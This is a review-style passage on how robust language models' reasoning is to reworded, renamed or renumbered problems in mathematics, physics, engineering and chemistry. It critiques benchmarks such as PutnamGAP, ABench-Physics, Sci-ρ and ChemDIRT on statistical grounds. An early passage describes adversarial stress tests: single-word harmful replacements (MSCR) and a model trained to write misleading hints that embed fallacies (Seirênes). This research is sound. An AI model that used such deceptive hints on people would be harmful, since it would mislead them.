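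Other research looks for changes that do damage. *MSCR* (2025) searches for harmful replacements of a single word in a problem, and these significantly reduced the accuracy of nearly all of the twelve models tested. The models' answers also became much longer, which matters when a test limits their length. The results therefore describe a bad case rather than the effect of ordinary rewording.

*Seirênes* (2026) trains one model to write hints that mislead another. A typical hint begins with a valid step and then introduces a fallacy, such as treating a fact about one part of a geometric figure as a symmetry of the whole. Such hints also reduced the accuracy of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on difficult mathematics. These hints differ from distractors because they are false and concern the solution itself. Trusting a bad argument is a different weakness from failing to ignore an irrelevant detail.

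None of these changes tests whether a model stops using a familiar method when it no longer applies. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) tests this by altering competition problems in two ways. Its simple changes are superficial. Its hard changes may look just as slight, but they make the original method fail, as friction on the slope did in the block problem. A model that has learned a shortcut can pass the original and the simple version but will fail the hard one. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) notes that the source problems are already at the highest difficulty level of their collection, and that the hard changes make them more complex still. A low score on the hard versions could therefore mean that a model kept using the old method or that the new problems were too difficult.

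### Renames and rewrites of competition problems

Hao and colleagues try to separate these explanations with plan-preserving rewrites, such as the buoy with only one cone. Their collection, PutnamGAP, covers all 1,051 problems set from 1938 to 2024 in the Putnam competition, a demanding mathematics contest for university students. It contains four renamed versions and one rewrite of each problem, for a total of 5,255 variants. Most of the older problems come from scanned books, so exact copies are less likely to be in the models' training data.

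For the renamed versions, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 proposes descriptive, unrelated, misleading and garbled names for the variables, and a program rejects any name already in use. Only the names change, so the mathematics stays the same.

To rewrite a problem, o3 first breaks the official solution into a network of claims, each linked to those it depends on. It then replaces every claim with a general description of the method used, such as "square always ≥ 0" or "move terms". Next, it changes one of the objects at the start of the argument and works forward through the network, applying the same method at each step. Finally, it writes a new question to match the new conclusion.

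The paper illustrates this with the inequality a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for positive numbers. One proof starts from (√a − √b)² ≥ 0, expands the square and moves the square-root term to the other side. The same steps with b + c in place of b give a + b + c ≥ 2√(ab + ac).

Five runs of o3 then judge the rewrite. It passes only if all five approve it in two consecutive rounds. Otherwise, o3 repairs and resubmits it, up to 15 times. Of the 1,051 rewrites, 64 needed repair, and all 64 eventually passed. Hao and colleagues calculate that the chance of a flawed rewrite getting through is below one in ten billion, but this assumes the judges' errors are independent, which is unlikely when all five are the same model. They also take the judges' error rate from an audit of 25 rejections, one of which was wrong, but this doesn't show how often the judges accept flawed rewrites.

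The better evidence is a manual check of 10% of the accepted rewrites, about 105 in all, which found no substantive errors. A sample of that size can't rule out flaws in up to 3% of the collection, but that would be too few to explain the results.

Hao and colleagues ran 18 models once on each version. These are six of them:

| Model | Original | Garbled names | Rewrite | Share of the original score lost on rewrites |
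|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 72.9% | 63.5% | 19% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 55.2% | 45.5% | 24% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.8% | 37.6% | 27.6% | 36% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.2% | 23.4% | 12.8% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 21.4% | 13.8% | 48% |

The paper reports a median loss of 10.3 points for rewrites and 2.1 for the most damaging kind of rename. The individual scores it lists give median losses of about 12 and 3 points, but the contrast is similar. Garbled names also reduced one model's accuracy from 93.6% to 89.3% on 514 algebra word problems from outside the competition.

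Hao and colleagues say that the gap between rewrites and renames does not close as models get stronger, which is true in percentage points. But as a share of the problems each model originally solved, the loss on rewrites is much smaller for the strongest models in the table than for the weakest.

A few models abandoned some problems when the variables had strange names. Claude Opus 4 failed some problems with misleading names that it had solved in their original form, and in 63% of these failures its answer was either very short or less than a quarter as long as its original solution. With descriptive names, the figure was 2%. Abandoned attempts, like refusals, are not evidence that the model confused one variable with another.

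### Are the rewrites simply harder?

To check to what extent the losses were due to harder algebra, Hao and colleagues used another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to compare the difficulty of each original problem and its rewrite, without labelling which was which. It rated the two equally difficult in 537 pairs, the rewrite harder in 487 and the rewrite easier in 27.

On the 537 equal pairs, the average accuracy of the 18 models fell from 21.5% to 18.1%, a loss of 3.4 points. The average loss over the whole collection was about 10 points, so it must have been about 17 points on the remaining pairs, nearly all of which have harder rewrites. Most of the overall loss therefore comes from rewrites that another model rated as more difficult. The equal pairs also had harder originals, so accuracy had less room to fall, but the loss is still smaller as a share of the original score, at 16% compared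 with 35% for the whole collection.

Some of the loss remains on the equal pairs, where accuracy fell for 17 of the 18 models. On the same problems, no kind of rename lowered accuracy by more than 2.0 points on average. A second check, on 333 pairs of similar length, found a loss of 5.6 points for rewrites and at most 3.1 for renames. Changing the setting seems to cause some difficulty of its own, but the evidence supports a gap of a few points rather than ten.

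One of the paper's examples shows how a rewritten problem can fail to test what it was meant to test. A 1938 problem lets the contestant choose between proving a fact about determinants and solving an equation built from a quadratic polynomial. On the original, o3 chose the polynomial. The rewrite drops that option and requires several results about determinants of 5 × 5 matrices. o3 had never shown that it could carry out the determinant plan, yet Hao and colleagues present its failure on the rewrite as a case of losing the plan.

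### How much of the loss under renaming is noise?

Renaming appears far more damaging when we count only the problems a model originally solved. The median model failed 40% of those problems after renaming and 70% after rewriting. Yet renaming hardly changed overall scores, so the models must also have solved almost as many problems that they had originally failed. Run-to-run variation would produce this pattern, but Hao and colleagues did not rerun the original problems on the 18 models to measure it.

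Descriptive names provide a rough substitute. Replacing r with "radius" should do no harm, and the paper treats this version as a sanity check. Pooled over all the models, 30% of the problems solved in the original notation were missed with descriptive names, but average accuracy moved by less than a point. The newly missed problems lowered accuracy by about 8.5 points, and the newly solved ones raised it by about 7.7.

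The same pooled loss was 34% for unrelated nouns, 36% for misleading terms, 36% for garbled strings and 57% for rewrites. If the 30% loss with descriptive names is close to what a simple rerun would lose, bad names account for about 4 to 6 percentage points and rewrites for about 27, partly because the rewrites are harder. Descriptive names are an imperfect baseline, since a long name might help on one problem and hurt on another. But most of the 40% probably has little to do with renaming.

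The grading may add to this variation. About three quarters of the problems ask for a proof, and the grading model is told to mark a proof incorrect for any gap or computational error, however small. A model can therefore have the right idea both times but fail once because of a careless mistake. After renaming, the models failed 40% of the proofs they had solved before, but only 24% of the calculations, where the grader mainly checks the final answer.

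Hao and colleagues also gave four of the models a second attempt, without any help, at renamed problems that the models had failed after solving the originals. The models solved between 23% and 27% of these, depending on the kind of name, so at least about a quarter of the apparent losses were not stable failures.

Only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was tested on rewrites more than once. It attempted 87 original problems and their rewrites three times, and its accuracy was 26, 22 and 20 points lower on the rewrites. Run-to-run variation cannot explain a loss that large, though much of it may occur because the rewrites are harder.

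### Supplying the start of an expert solution

The second attempts without help were the control condition of a larger experiment. Hao and colleagues also gave the models the beginning of a correct solution, to test whether failures on renamed problems differ in kind from failures on rewrites. They cut the expert's solution at its first important equation and removed anything that would reveal the answer. For renamed problems, a further condition gave the model the beginning of its own earlier correct solution, with the new names put in.

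| Type of variant | Solved with no help | With the expert's start | With the model's own start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive names | 27% | 44% | 31% |
| Unrelated nouns | 23% | 41% | 31% |
| Misleading terms | 25% | 38% | 30% |
| Garbled strings | 24% | 35% | 23% |
| Rewrites | 16% | 23% | not applicable |

On renamed problems, the expert's start turned 90 failures into successes and 28 successes into failures, compared with no help. On rewrites, it turned 15 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures, a difference that is not quite significant (p = 0.08). Hao and colleagues conclude that the expert's start helps on renamed problems but not on rewrites.

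The numbers do not support such a sharp contrast. The ratio of successes to failures is 3.2 for renames and 2.5 for rewrites. Only the first is significant, mainly because it is based on 118 changed results rather than 21. With as many rewrites as renamed problems, the ratio of 2.5 would have been significant too. The experiment shows that models still fail most rewrites after a good start, but it does not show that a good start has no effect on rewrites.

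More surprisingly, giving the model the opening of its own correct solution did not help significantly more than asking again (p = 0.08), whereas giving it the opening of the expert's solution did. The model's own opening was already in the new notation, so it should have corrected any confusion about which new name stood for which quantity. In the 12 pairs of cases that the researchers read, the expert had usually committed early to something useful, such as the general form of the answer or a choice of coordinates. Many of these failures may therefore have come from an unlucky choice of approach, which could also happen on a second attempt at the original problem.

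GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the four models, was an exception. Its own start helped it more than the expert's did for every kind of name, perhaps because the expert's was too concise for it to continue. Some of the model's own starts also had defects, because the renaming software sometimes replaced the English word "a" along with the variable a.

Hao and colleagues also found that when a model failed a renamed problem, its solution shared fewer words and symbols with its own earlier correct solution than when it succeeded, by 0.75 standard deviations on average. The difference was only 0.23 standard deviations when they compared the same solutions with the expert's. They call this pattern self-inconsistency and consider it the distinguishing feature of failures on renamed problems. But a failed second attempt at the unchanged problem would probably show much the same pattern, since a wrong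 solution has to differ from the right one somewhere.

### A newer model

Hao and colleagues later also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 100 of the problems. Among those with usable answers to both versions, its accuracy fell from 57% to 33% on rewrites (24 problems went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right) and from 59% to 47% with garbled names. The other three kinds of rename lowered its accuracy by 3 to 8 points, but none of these drops was significant in such a small sample. Only 79 of the 100 rewrites produced a usable answer, and Hao and colleagues did not separately analyze the rewrites that were no harder than their originals.

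DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 24 points, more than any of the 18 earlier models lost on the full collection, so a newer model is not necessarily more robust. But this is only one model, and Hao and colleagues report that the Robust Reasoning Benchmark found frontier models largely resilient to changes in the text of competition problems.

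## Does the same happen in physics and across the sciences?

To solve a physics problem, a model has to recognise what kind of situation the problem describes. The slope problem never mentions energy, so a solver has to see that using energy gives a short solution before doing any arithmetic. A new setting or an extra measurement could make the situation harder to recognise, so rewording might harm performance more in physics than in school mathematics.

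Some published results suggest that the same happens in physics. Researchers have reported that scores fell by more than 20 points when they changed only the numbers in physics problems, compared with a few points for most models in school mathematics. But the largest losses come from tests that give credit only when a model solves every variant of a problem. Under that rule, variation between runs is enough to lower scores.

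### New numbers in physics

*ABench-Physics* reports that the accuracy of 15 models fell by an average of 22.5 percentage points when software changed the constants in 100 physics problems. The benchmark also has 400 harder problems that never change, but the drop appears to be measured on the same 100 problems before and after the change, because the results table lists both scores under that set.

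The scoring rule, however, is different. Before the change, a model needs one correct answer per problem. Afterwards, each problem has three versions, and the model gets credit only if it comes within 1% of the right answer on all of them. These are six of the models:

| Model | Original numbers | All new versions right | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79% | 51% | 28 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 77% | 55% | 22 points |
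| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 75% | 53% | 22 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 51% | 19 points |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 39% | 20 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 49% | 22% | 27 points |

Run-to-run variation could produce all 15 results, even if changing the numbers had no effect. For example, a model that always solves 42 of the 100 problems and has a 57% chance on each of the other 58 would solve 75 on an average attempt, but would solve only about 53 on all three attempts. These match Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores. New numbers may still have caused much of the fall, but the paper reports no repeated runs of the unchanged problems for comparison.

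The paper concludes that models often rely on superficial pattern matching, and that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produces reasoning models, makes them more resistant to new numbers. The scores do not support the second claim. The reasoning model o3 lost the most, at 28 points, while GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, tied with one other model for the smallest loss, at 19 points.

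These were the leading models of mid-2025. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists audited the questions in several leading physics tests and found that frontier models now solve well-defined, textbook-style problems with near-perfect accuracy. After the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The physicists attribute the models' apparent weakness to flawed questions and grading. The audit did not measure the effect of changing the numbers in a problem, but it shows how much errors in a test can lower a score.

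### New numbers in atmospheric science

*AtmosSci-Bench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison because it scored original and altered questions in the same way. The team turned 67 questions from university courses in subjects such as hydrology and ocean physics into multiple-choice templates. Experts gave each variable a realistic range and added rules to keep the situation physically possible. A program then calculated the new answers. Across ten versions of each question, OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 89.1% and GPT-4o averaged 58.2%.

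Across sets of 67 questions, the standard deviation of the score was 3.3 points for o3-mini and 5.2 for GPT-4o. If each model were equally likely to solve every question, chance alone would produce standard deviations of 3.8 and 6.0 points. As with *GSM-Symbolic*, the spread alone is therefore not evidence of fragility.

Comparing the altered questions with the originals is more informative. Li and colleagues tested four reasoning models on 30 versions of each question, and all four scored higher with the original numbers than they did on average with new ones. The table gives the gap in standard deviations of the 30 scores. The estimates in points assume that the scores varied about as much as they did over ten versions.

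| Model | Gap in standard deviations | Estimated gap | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.63 | 2 points | 26% |
| o3-mini | 1.04 | 3 points | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.30 | 4 points | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 2.31 | 10 points | 1% |

Only the result for QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, is statistically significant. A second calculation puts the probability of such a result arising by chance at 2.5%. With four models in the test, the probability that at least one would reach that level by chance is about 10%.

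All four gaps are in the same direction, which is suggestive, but the models answered the same questions, so slightly easier numbers in the originals could have helped all four. Li and colleagues accept that chance could explain most of the gaps, but they still suspect contamination, meaning that test problems or their solutions were in the models' training data. A more sensitive test would compare each question with its own variants, as Długosz and colleagues did for school mathematics.

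### Problems that depend on a figure

*Sci-ρ* (Azmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and much larger test, with 606 templates for secondary-school and pre-university questions: 199 in mathematics, 195 in physics, 137 in chemistry, 52 in computer science and 23 in biology. Every question depends on a figure, such as a circuit, a graph or a molecule. Software generates ten versions of each template by changing the numbers, colours, shapes, arrangement of objects or type of mathematical function. Replacing a linear function with a quadratic one may require a different method, so not all of these changes are superficial.

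Azmi and colleagues tested 17 models that accept images. In each cell of this table, the first figure is the average accuracy on the English questions, and the second is the share of templates for which the model got all ten versions right:

| Subject | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90% / 72% | 86% / 66% | 85% / 60% | 82% / 49% |
| Physics | 95% / 85% | 90% / 69% | 87% / 56% | 87% / 49% |
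| Chemistry | 94% / 79% | 92% / 70% | 91% / 66% | 88% / 43% |
| Computer science | 95% / 85% | 91% / 75% | 89% / 64% | 89% / 58% |
| Biology | 72% / 48% | 72% / 44% | 66% / 39% | 68% / 26% |

GPT-5.4 answered 463 of 6,060 questions incorrectly, and its scores imply that all these errors came from 134 of the 606 templates. It answered all ten versions of a template correctly for 78% of templates, compared with the 45% expected if every question had carried the same risk of error. On the other 134 templates, it got an average of about 3.5 of the ten versions wrong.

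Those failures could come from the changes or from run-to-run variation, and none of the paper's measures uses repeated runs of an unchanged question to separate the two. Many also involve vision more than reasoning. Azmi and colleagues examined 52 templates that GPT-5.4 had failed and attributed 63% of the failures to misreading the figure, 29% to faulty knowledge or logic, and 8% to calculation. GPT-5.4's error rate was 5.5% on questions that varied in their numbers and 37% on questions that varied in colour, although there were only 100 of the latter.

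In one case, the figure seems to have interfered with the reasoning itself. The question shows a parabola and a line crossing it at points A and B, and the task is to find where the tangent to the parabola is parallel to the line. For any parabola, the answer is halfway between the x-coordinates of A and B. In one version those coordinates are −2.48 and 1.68, and GPT-5.4 correctly answered −0.40. In another version the answer is 0.01. GPT-5.4 began the right calculation but gave a wrong answer, and Azmi and colleagues attribute the error to the figure, where the point appears to be almost at zero. The test's 1% tolerance is also very strict here, accepting only answers between 0.0099 and 0.0101.

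The paper also grades the written steps of five models. Precision is the share of a model's steps that are valid, and recall is the share of the reference solution's steps that the model covers. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a solution to the slope problem covers all three steps of the reference but adds a fourth, invalid one, its recall is 1, its precision is 0.75 and its F1 score is about 0.86.

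On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5.4 averaged 92 in physics, but 79 when only the worst of its ten solutions for each template counted. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, the scores were 51 and 21. The quality of written solutions therefore varies across versions, as final answers do. However, GPT-5.4 graded the solutions, including its own, and inconsistent grading would also lower the worst of ten scores.

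### Proprietary and open-weight models

In physics, the all-ten rule lowered the scores of the three proprietary models in *Sci-ρ* by 10 to 24 points and those of the 14 open-weight models by 29 to 39 points. Most of the open-weight models also started with lower accuracy, which by itself usually increases the loss under this rule.

Consistency is fairer to compare between models with similar average accuracy. In physics, the proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-122B all averaged about 87%, but they got all ten versions right for 63%, 56% and 49% of the templates, respectively. In chemistry, however, Gemini led Qwen3.5-27B by only 2 points on getting all ten right and by 1 point on average accuracy. The two Qwen models differ from each other more than the better one differs from Gemini, so whether a model's weights are public is a poor guide to its consistency.

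For the strongest models tested, translating a question was less harmful than changing its figure. When Azmi and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages and left the figures in English, average accuracy hardly changed for GPT-5.4 and the two Gemini models, although gains and losses on individual questions could have cancelled out. The smaller open-weight models lost accuracy, most of all in Swahili.

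### Rewritten engineering problems

In *EngiBench*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 1,760 engineering problems, including 43 open-ended design tasks that they marked out of ten. They compared average accuracy before and after a rewrite, which avoids the exaggerated losses that an all-or-nothing scoring rule would give.

| Type of problem | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
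| One step | 82.9% | 81.5% |
| Several steps | 66.6% | 61.6% |
| Open-ended | 5.37 out of 10 | 5.34 out of 10 |

On the multi-step problems, the small model Qwen2.5-7B lost 11.4 points and GPT-4.1 Nano 9.3, but Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.2.

Some of the 5-point loss may come from harder problems. The paper describes the changes to wording and numbers as minor, but the language model that made them was instructed to make the answer "as difficult as possible" while keeping it correct. For the open-ended tasks, the instructions were to keep all the values and change only the wording, and the average score hardly moved. However, these tasks have no single correct answer, so a mark out of ten could miss many changes in the reasoning.

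*EngTrace* (2025) tests wording alone more cleanly by paraphrasing 275 engineering problems from 114 templates. Scores rose or fell by at most 0.05 for nine of the eleven models, and no model's change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

*EngiBench* also includes a version of each one-step and multi-step problem with the engineering removed, leaving only the mathematics. The models averaged 79.2% on these versions of the multi-step problems, compared with 66.6% on the originals. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is translating a description into mathematics.

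That is plausible, but the conversion can also remove much of the reasoning a problem requires. In one example, the task is to find the length of a floating platform, 2 m wide, that sinks 0.01 m under a load of 60 kg. The platform displaces its load's weight in water, so the length is 60 / (2 × 0.01 × 1000) = 3 m. In the mathematical version, the model only has to evaluate that expression. A model that had never learned about buoyancy could do this, so the higher score doesn't show whether the original wording confused the model or the model didn't know the physics.

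### Nineteen problems in eight versions

De Zarzà and colleagues test a wider range of changes, but on only 19 problems. These cover physics, chemistry, biology, economics and four branches of mathematics, with an average of fewer than three problems per field. Seven open-weight models received each problem in its original form and in seven altered versions, including the exam, business and contrastive ones.

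The study does not score answers as right or wrong. Instead, software converts each solution into a list of 384 numbers, e, intended to represent its meaning. The score compares the model's solution s with a reference solution s*:

Score(s, s*) = (e_s · e_s*) / (‖e_s‖ ‖e_s*‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. A response counts as stable if its score is within 0.05 of the score for the original problem.

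Scoring solutions by their resemblance to a reference is a poor way to measure correctness, since it can penalise a correct solution that uses a different method. The ranking of the models is also suspicious. Hermes 4 405B, which is based on Meta's Llama, scored 0.618, while DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.470. But on the atmospheric science questions, an earlier version of DeepSeek-R1 had solved 88.5% and Llama 3.1 405B only 54.3%.

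DeepSeek-R1 may have scored badly because de Zarzà and colleagues limited every response to 1,024 tokens. In the study by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 used about 6,400 tokens of reasoning per question, and QwQ-32B became more accurate as its limit rose from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The 19 problems may need less reasoning, but a reasoning model could easily have reached the limit before giving an answer. Each version was also run only once, with random sampling, so every measured change includes run-to-run variation.

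The paper's main conclusion is that larger models are less stable. The best evidence would come from models of different sizes in the same family, and there are three such pairs:

| Family | Parameters | Average change in score | Stable responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 0.049 | 79.6% |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 0.072 | 69.7% |
| Hermes 4 | 70 billion | 0.086 | 50.7% |
| Hermes 4 | 405 billion | 0.109 | 67.1% |
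| gpt-oss | 20 billion | 0.211 | 27.0% |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion | 0.143 | 64.5% |

Only Qwen3 fits the conclusion on both measures. The larger Hermes model has a bigger average change but more stable responses. The larger gpt-oss model is more stable on both measures, although the paper's text describes it as less stable on several. None of these three pairs is among those the paper lists as differing significantly in stability.

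De Zarzà and colleagues also report that the contrastive version lowered every model's score, by between 0.088 and 0.449 on average. They present this as a universal weakness, but a model given a problem together with an alternative scenario may reasonably discuss both, and its solution will look less like the reference even if the answer is right. The average changes in the table include this version, although it does not preserve the problem's meaning. For the larger gpt-oss model, it accounts for at least 45% of the average change.

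The exam and business versions hardly affected the scores of most models. If a new setting had often led models to switch methods, their solutions should have become less similar to the reference. This is mild evidence that changing the setting does little harm, but it can't show whether the answers stayed correct.

### Irrelevant facts in physics

In school mathematics, distractors hurt performance more than new names or numbers did, but these science studies barely test distractors. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) includes one small example. An object with a mass of 2 kg moves at 3 m/s around a circle with a radius of 1 m, and the question asks for the force that keeps it on its path (mv²/r = 18 N). The problem also gives an irrelevant detail, the temperature of the track's outer wall, as 9, 18, 27 or 45 °C.

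When the problem included an irrelevant temperature of 18 °C, the same number as the correct answer, a Qwen model's probability for that answer fell by a factor of about ten. A test of accuracy would have missed this effect, because the model gave the same wrong answer, 6 N, at every temperature. Since the model could not solve the problem anyway, this is not a loss of robustness in the sense used here, but it shows that an irrelevant number can influence a model without changing its answer.

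*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tests eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, in multi-turn scientific conversations. The models' scores fell when the conversations included misleading material, such as confusions of correlation with causation and pressure from an authority. Like the deceptive hints in *Seirênes*, this material is misleading rather than just irrelevant, so it tests a different ability from ignoring irrelevant facts.

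### Are the effects larger than in mathematics?

*Sci-ρ* allows the most direct comparison because the same 17 models answered questions in each subject under the same rules. Their scores fell by an average of 30 points in mathematics, 31 in physics, 31 in computer science and 33 in chemistry when all ten versions of a question had to be answered correctly. Biology has only 23 templates, too few to add much. Misread figures and run-to-run variation affect these losses in every subject, though perhaps not equally. The strongest model, GPT-5.4, lost 10 points in physics and 18 in mathematics, the opposite of what one would expect if physical settings made reasoning more fragile.

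*EngiBench* and *AtmosSci-Bench* allow a looser comparison with mathematics because, like most of the mathematics studies, they report average accuracy on original and altered problems. In engineering, average losses were 1 to 5 points on problems with definite answers. In atmospheric science, estimated losses were 2 to 4 points for three models and about 10 for QwQ-32B. In mathematics, few models lost a statistically significant amount when school problems had new names and numbers. The median model lost 2 or 3 points on renamed Putnam problems and 10 to 12 on rewritten ones. These studies used different models and kinds of change, so the figures agree only roughly, but they give no reason to think that reasoning is much more fragile in science than in mathematics.

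The 22.5 points in *ABench-Physics* are not directly comparable with these averages. The paper's closest counterpart in mathematics is *VAR-MATH* (2025), which recommends giving credit for a problem only if the model solves every version of it, up to five. The similarity scores from de Zarzà and colleagues do not correspond to a number of wrong answers.

Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest is GPT-5.4. Newer models may lose less accuracy, but the mathematics results are a reason not to assume they lose none. *GSM-SEM* (2026) notes that earlier studies found smaller declines in newer models, yet all 14 of the recent models it tested did worse when school problems were rewritten to describe a different situation with the same calculation and answer.

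The mathematics and science studies differ most in what they test. Adding one irrelevant clause to school mathematics problems lowered accuracy by 20 to 60 points, but none of the larger science studies includes a comparable test with graded answers. A physics version would be easy to build, because almost any mechanics problem can include a mass, temperature or material that the solution does not need.

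## What happens in chemistry, biology and medicine?

Chemists, biologists and doctors often have several accepted names for the same thing. A molecule has a formal name and many written codes, and a medicine has a generic name and usually a few brand names. Swapping these names changes the wording of a question but not its answer, so they provide a ready-made way to create variants. Unlike the larger physics studies, medical research also includes a graded test of irrelevant details.

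### One molecule, many spellings

SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. Each letter stands for an atom, atoms written next to each other are bonded, and the notation usually leaves out hydrogen atoms. The string follows a path through the molecule, and one molecule can have many equivalent strings (*Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models*, 2026). Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is a chain of two carbon atoms with an oxygen atom at one end. Its SMILES is CCO if the path starts at the carbon end and OCC if it starts at the oxygen.

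| SMILES | Molecule | How the string arises |
|---|---|---|
| CCO | Ethanol | Starts at the carbon end |
| OCC | Ethanol | Starts at the oxygen |
| C(O)C | Ethanol | Starts in the middle, with the oxygen as a side branch |
| COC | Dimethyl ether | A different molecule, with the oxygen between the carbons |
| c1ccccc1 | Benzene | The two 1s mark the atoms that join to close the ring |
| c8ccccc8 | Benzene | The same ring with a different label |
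| C1=CC=CC=C1 | Benzene | "Kekulized", with alternating double bonds written out |

Swapping two letters of CCO can give the same molecule or a different one, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it changes the meaning, as in the slope problem. *SELFIES and the future of molecular string representations* (2022) lists as a weakness of SMILES that one molecule can have several spellings. Chemistry software usually handles this by using fixed rules to choose one spelling, called the canonical one.

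Language models do worse when the same molecule is written as a different text string from the usual one. *MolecularIQ* (2026) asks models to count features of a molecule or say where in it they occur. Accuracy fell consistently when the strings started from a random atom or were Kekulized. It also fell when the ring labels were replaced with random numbers between 1 and 100. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models, too, generally did worse with randomized strings. In one task, models match each atom in one string to the same atom in another. The paper suggests that when the two strings share long identical stretches, a model can match the text without working out the structure.

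*MolecularIQ* concludes that models often memorize patterns of notation instead of reasoning about the molecule. The ring labels are the best evidence for this, because relabelling a ring doesn't change the order of the atoms. Randomized strings are weaker evidence, because they can contain more branches, as C(O)C does, and so may be harder for any reader to follow. Writing the same molecule differently also seems to disturb how models represent it internally, at least those trained specifically on chemical text (*What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, 2026).

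### ChemDIRT

Inae, Gunn and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on 4,484 chemistry examples in *ChemDIRT*. They posed many of the tasks in four wordings, and for some tasks they wrote the molecules both in SMILES notation and as standard IUPAC names.

Their most striking result was on ClinTox, a set of 148 molecules where the model must say whether each compound failed clinical trials because it was toxic. Depending on the wording, Llama 3 scored from 9.5% to 90.5%, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer OpenAI model, scored from 23.6% to 89.9%.

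The models may have done little reasoning on this task under any wording, so these swings don't necessarily show that their reasoning collapsed. Several models have the same score under every wording, either 9.5% or 90.5%. This would happen if 14 of the 148 molecules had one label and 134 had the other, and each model always gave the same answer. Llama 3's best and worst scores are those two figures, so the wording probably switched it from always saying yes to always saying no. Even GPT-5.6 Luna's best score, 133 out of 148, is one fewer than it would get by always giving the more common answer.

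The other tasks help to put this in proportion. The table gives the average accuracy of three newer models over the four wordings, with the standard deviation between wordings:

| Task | Same answer every time | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it enter the brain? (204 molecules) | 77% | 80% ± 4 | 81% ± 2 | 53% ± 9 |
| Does it act against HIV? (100) | 70% | 73% ± 2 | 59% ± 6 | 61% ± 12 |
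| Balance the equation (100) | not applicable | 88% ± 4 | 60% ± 6 | 75% ± 20 |

No model does much better on the first two tasks than it would by always giving the same answer. Robustness concerns problems a model can solve, so we can learn little about it from these tasks. Balancing a chemical equation does take several steps, and GPT-5.6 Luna's spread of 20 points on that task is far more than the 4 or so that chance would produce on 100 problems.

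Even so, this is a test of quick answers, because Inae and colleagues capped replies at 128 tokens, or 256 for models that write out their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 counted the carbon atoms in a molecule correctly only 13% of the time, which suggests it had too few tokens to count them one by one.

Changing the notation also changed some scores. Among the cases Inae and colleagues highlight, Mistral scored 16 points higher at counting rings with IUPAC names, while Llama 2 scored 13 points higher at judging chemical similarity with SMILES. But a new notation can also change how a problem is solved. Counting the carbons in CCO means counting the letter C, whereas counting them in "ethanol" requires knowing that "eth-" means two. Using a different SMILES string for the same molecule is therefore a cleaner test of robustness.

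*ChemPro* (2026) measures difficulty rather than robustness, because it compares easier questions with harder ones instead of using either kind of variant. It sorts school chemistry questions into four levels of difficulty, and Falcon3 7B, a small open-weight model, scored 92%, 94%, 70% and 58% on them, from easiest to hardest. Harder questions tend to need more steps, which gives more chances for error. A solver who gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 86% of three-step solutions without error and 60% of ten-step ones, however the question is worded.

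### Choosing genes from a table

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three leading models of the time a table comparing gene activity in lung tumours and nearby lymph nodes. For each gene, the table listed the size of the difference and an adjusted p-value, which is lower when the evidence is stronger. The models had to pick genes using only these numbers, and Riasat ran each prompt ten times at temperature zero.

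She scored two lists of genes, A and B, by the number they share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A score of 1 means the lists are identical. The first three rows below compare a model's list with the reference answer, and the last row compares the lists the same model gave under two prompts.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
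| List the genes at or below 0.05 (there are none) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| List the genes above 0.05 and up to 0.10 (there are 35) | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Pick the 20 most promising of 127 genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pick 20 under two different prompts | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The models gave almost the same lists on every run, including when the lists were wrong. This consistency is expected at temperature zero, but it confirms that repeating a question does not show whether the answer is correct.

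The second task is the fairest, since it only requires reading a column of numbers, which a one-line program could do without mistakes. Gemini's score is consistent with a list of about 125 genes that includes all 35 correct ones, as if it had used the looser limit of 0.15, which 127 genes meet. GPT-5.2's results are consistent with a list of 46 genes, 26 of them correct.

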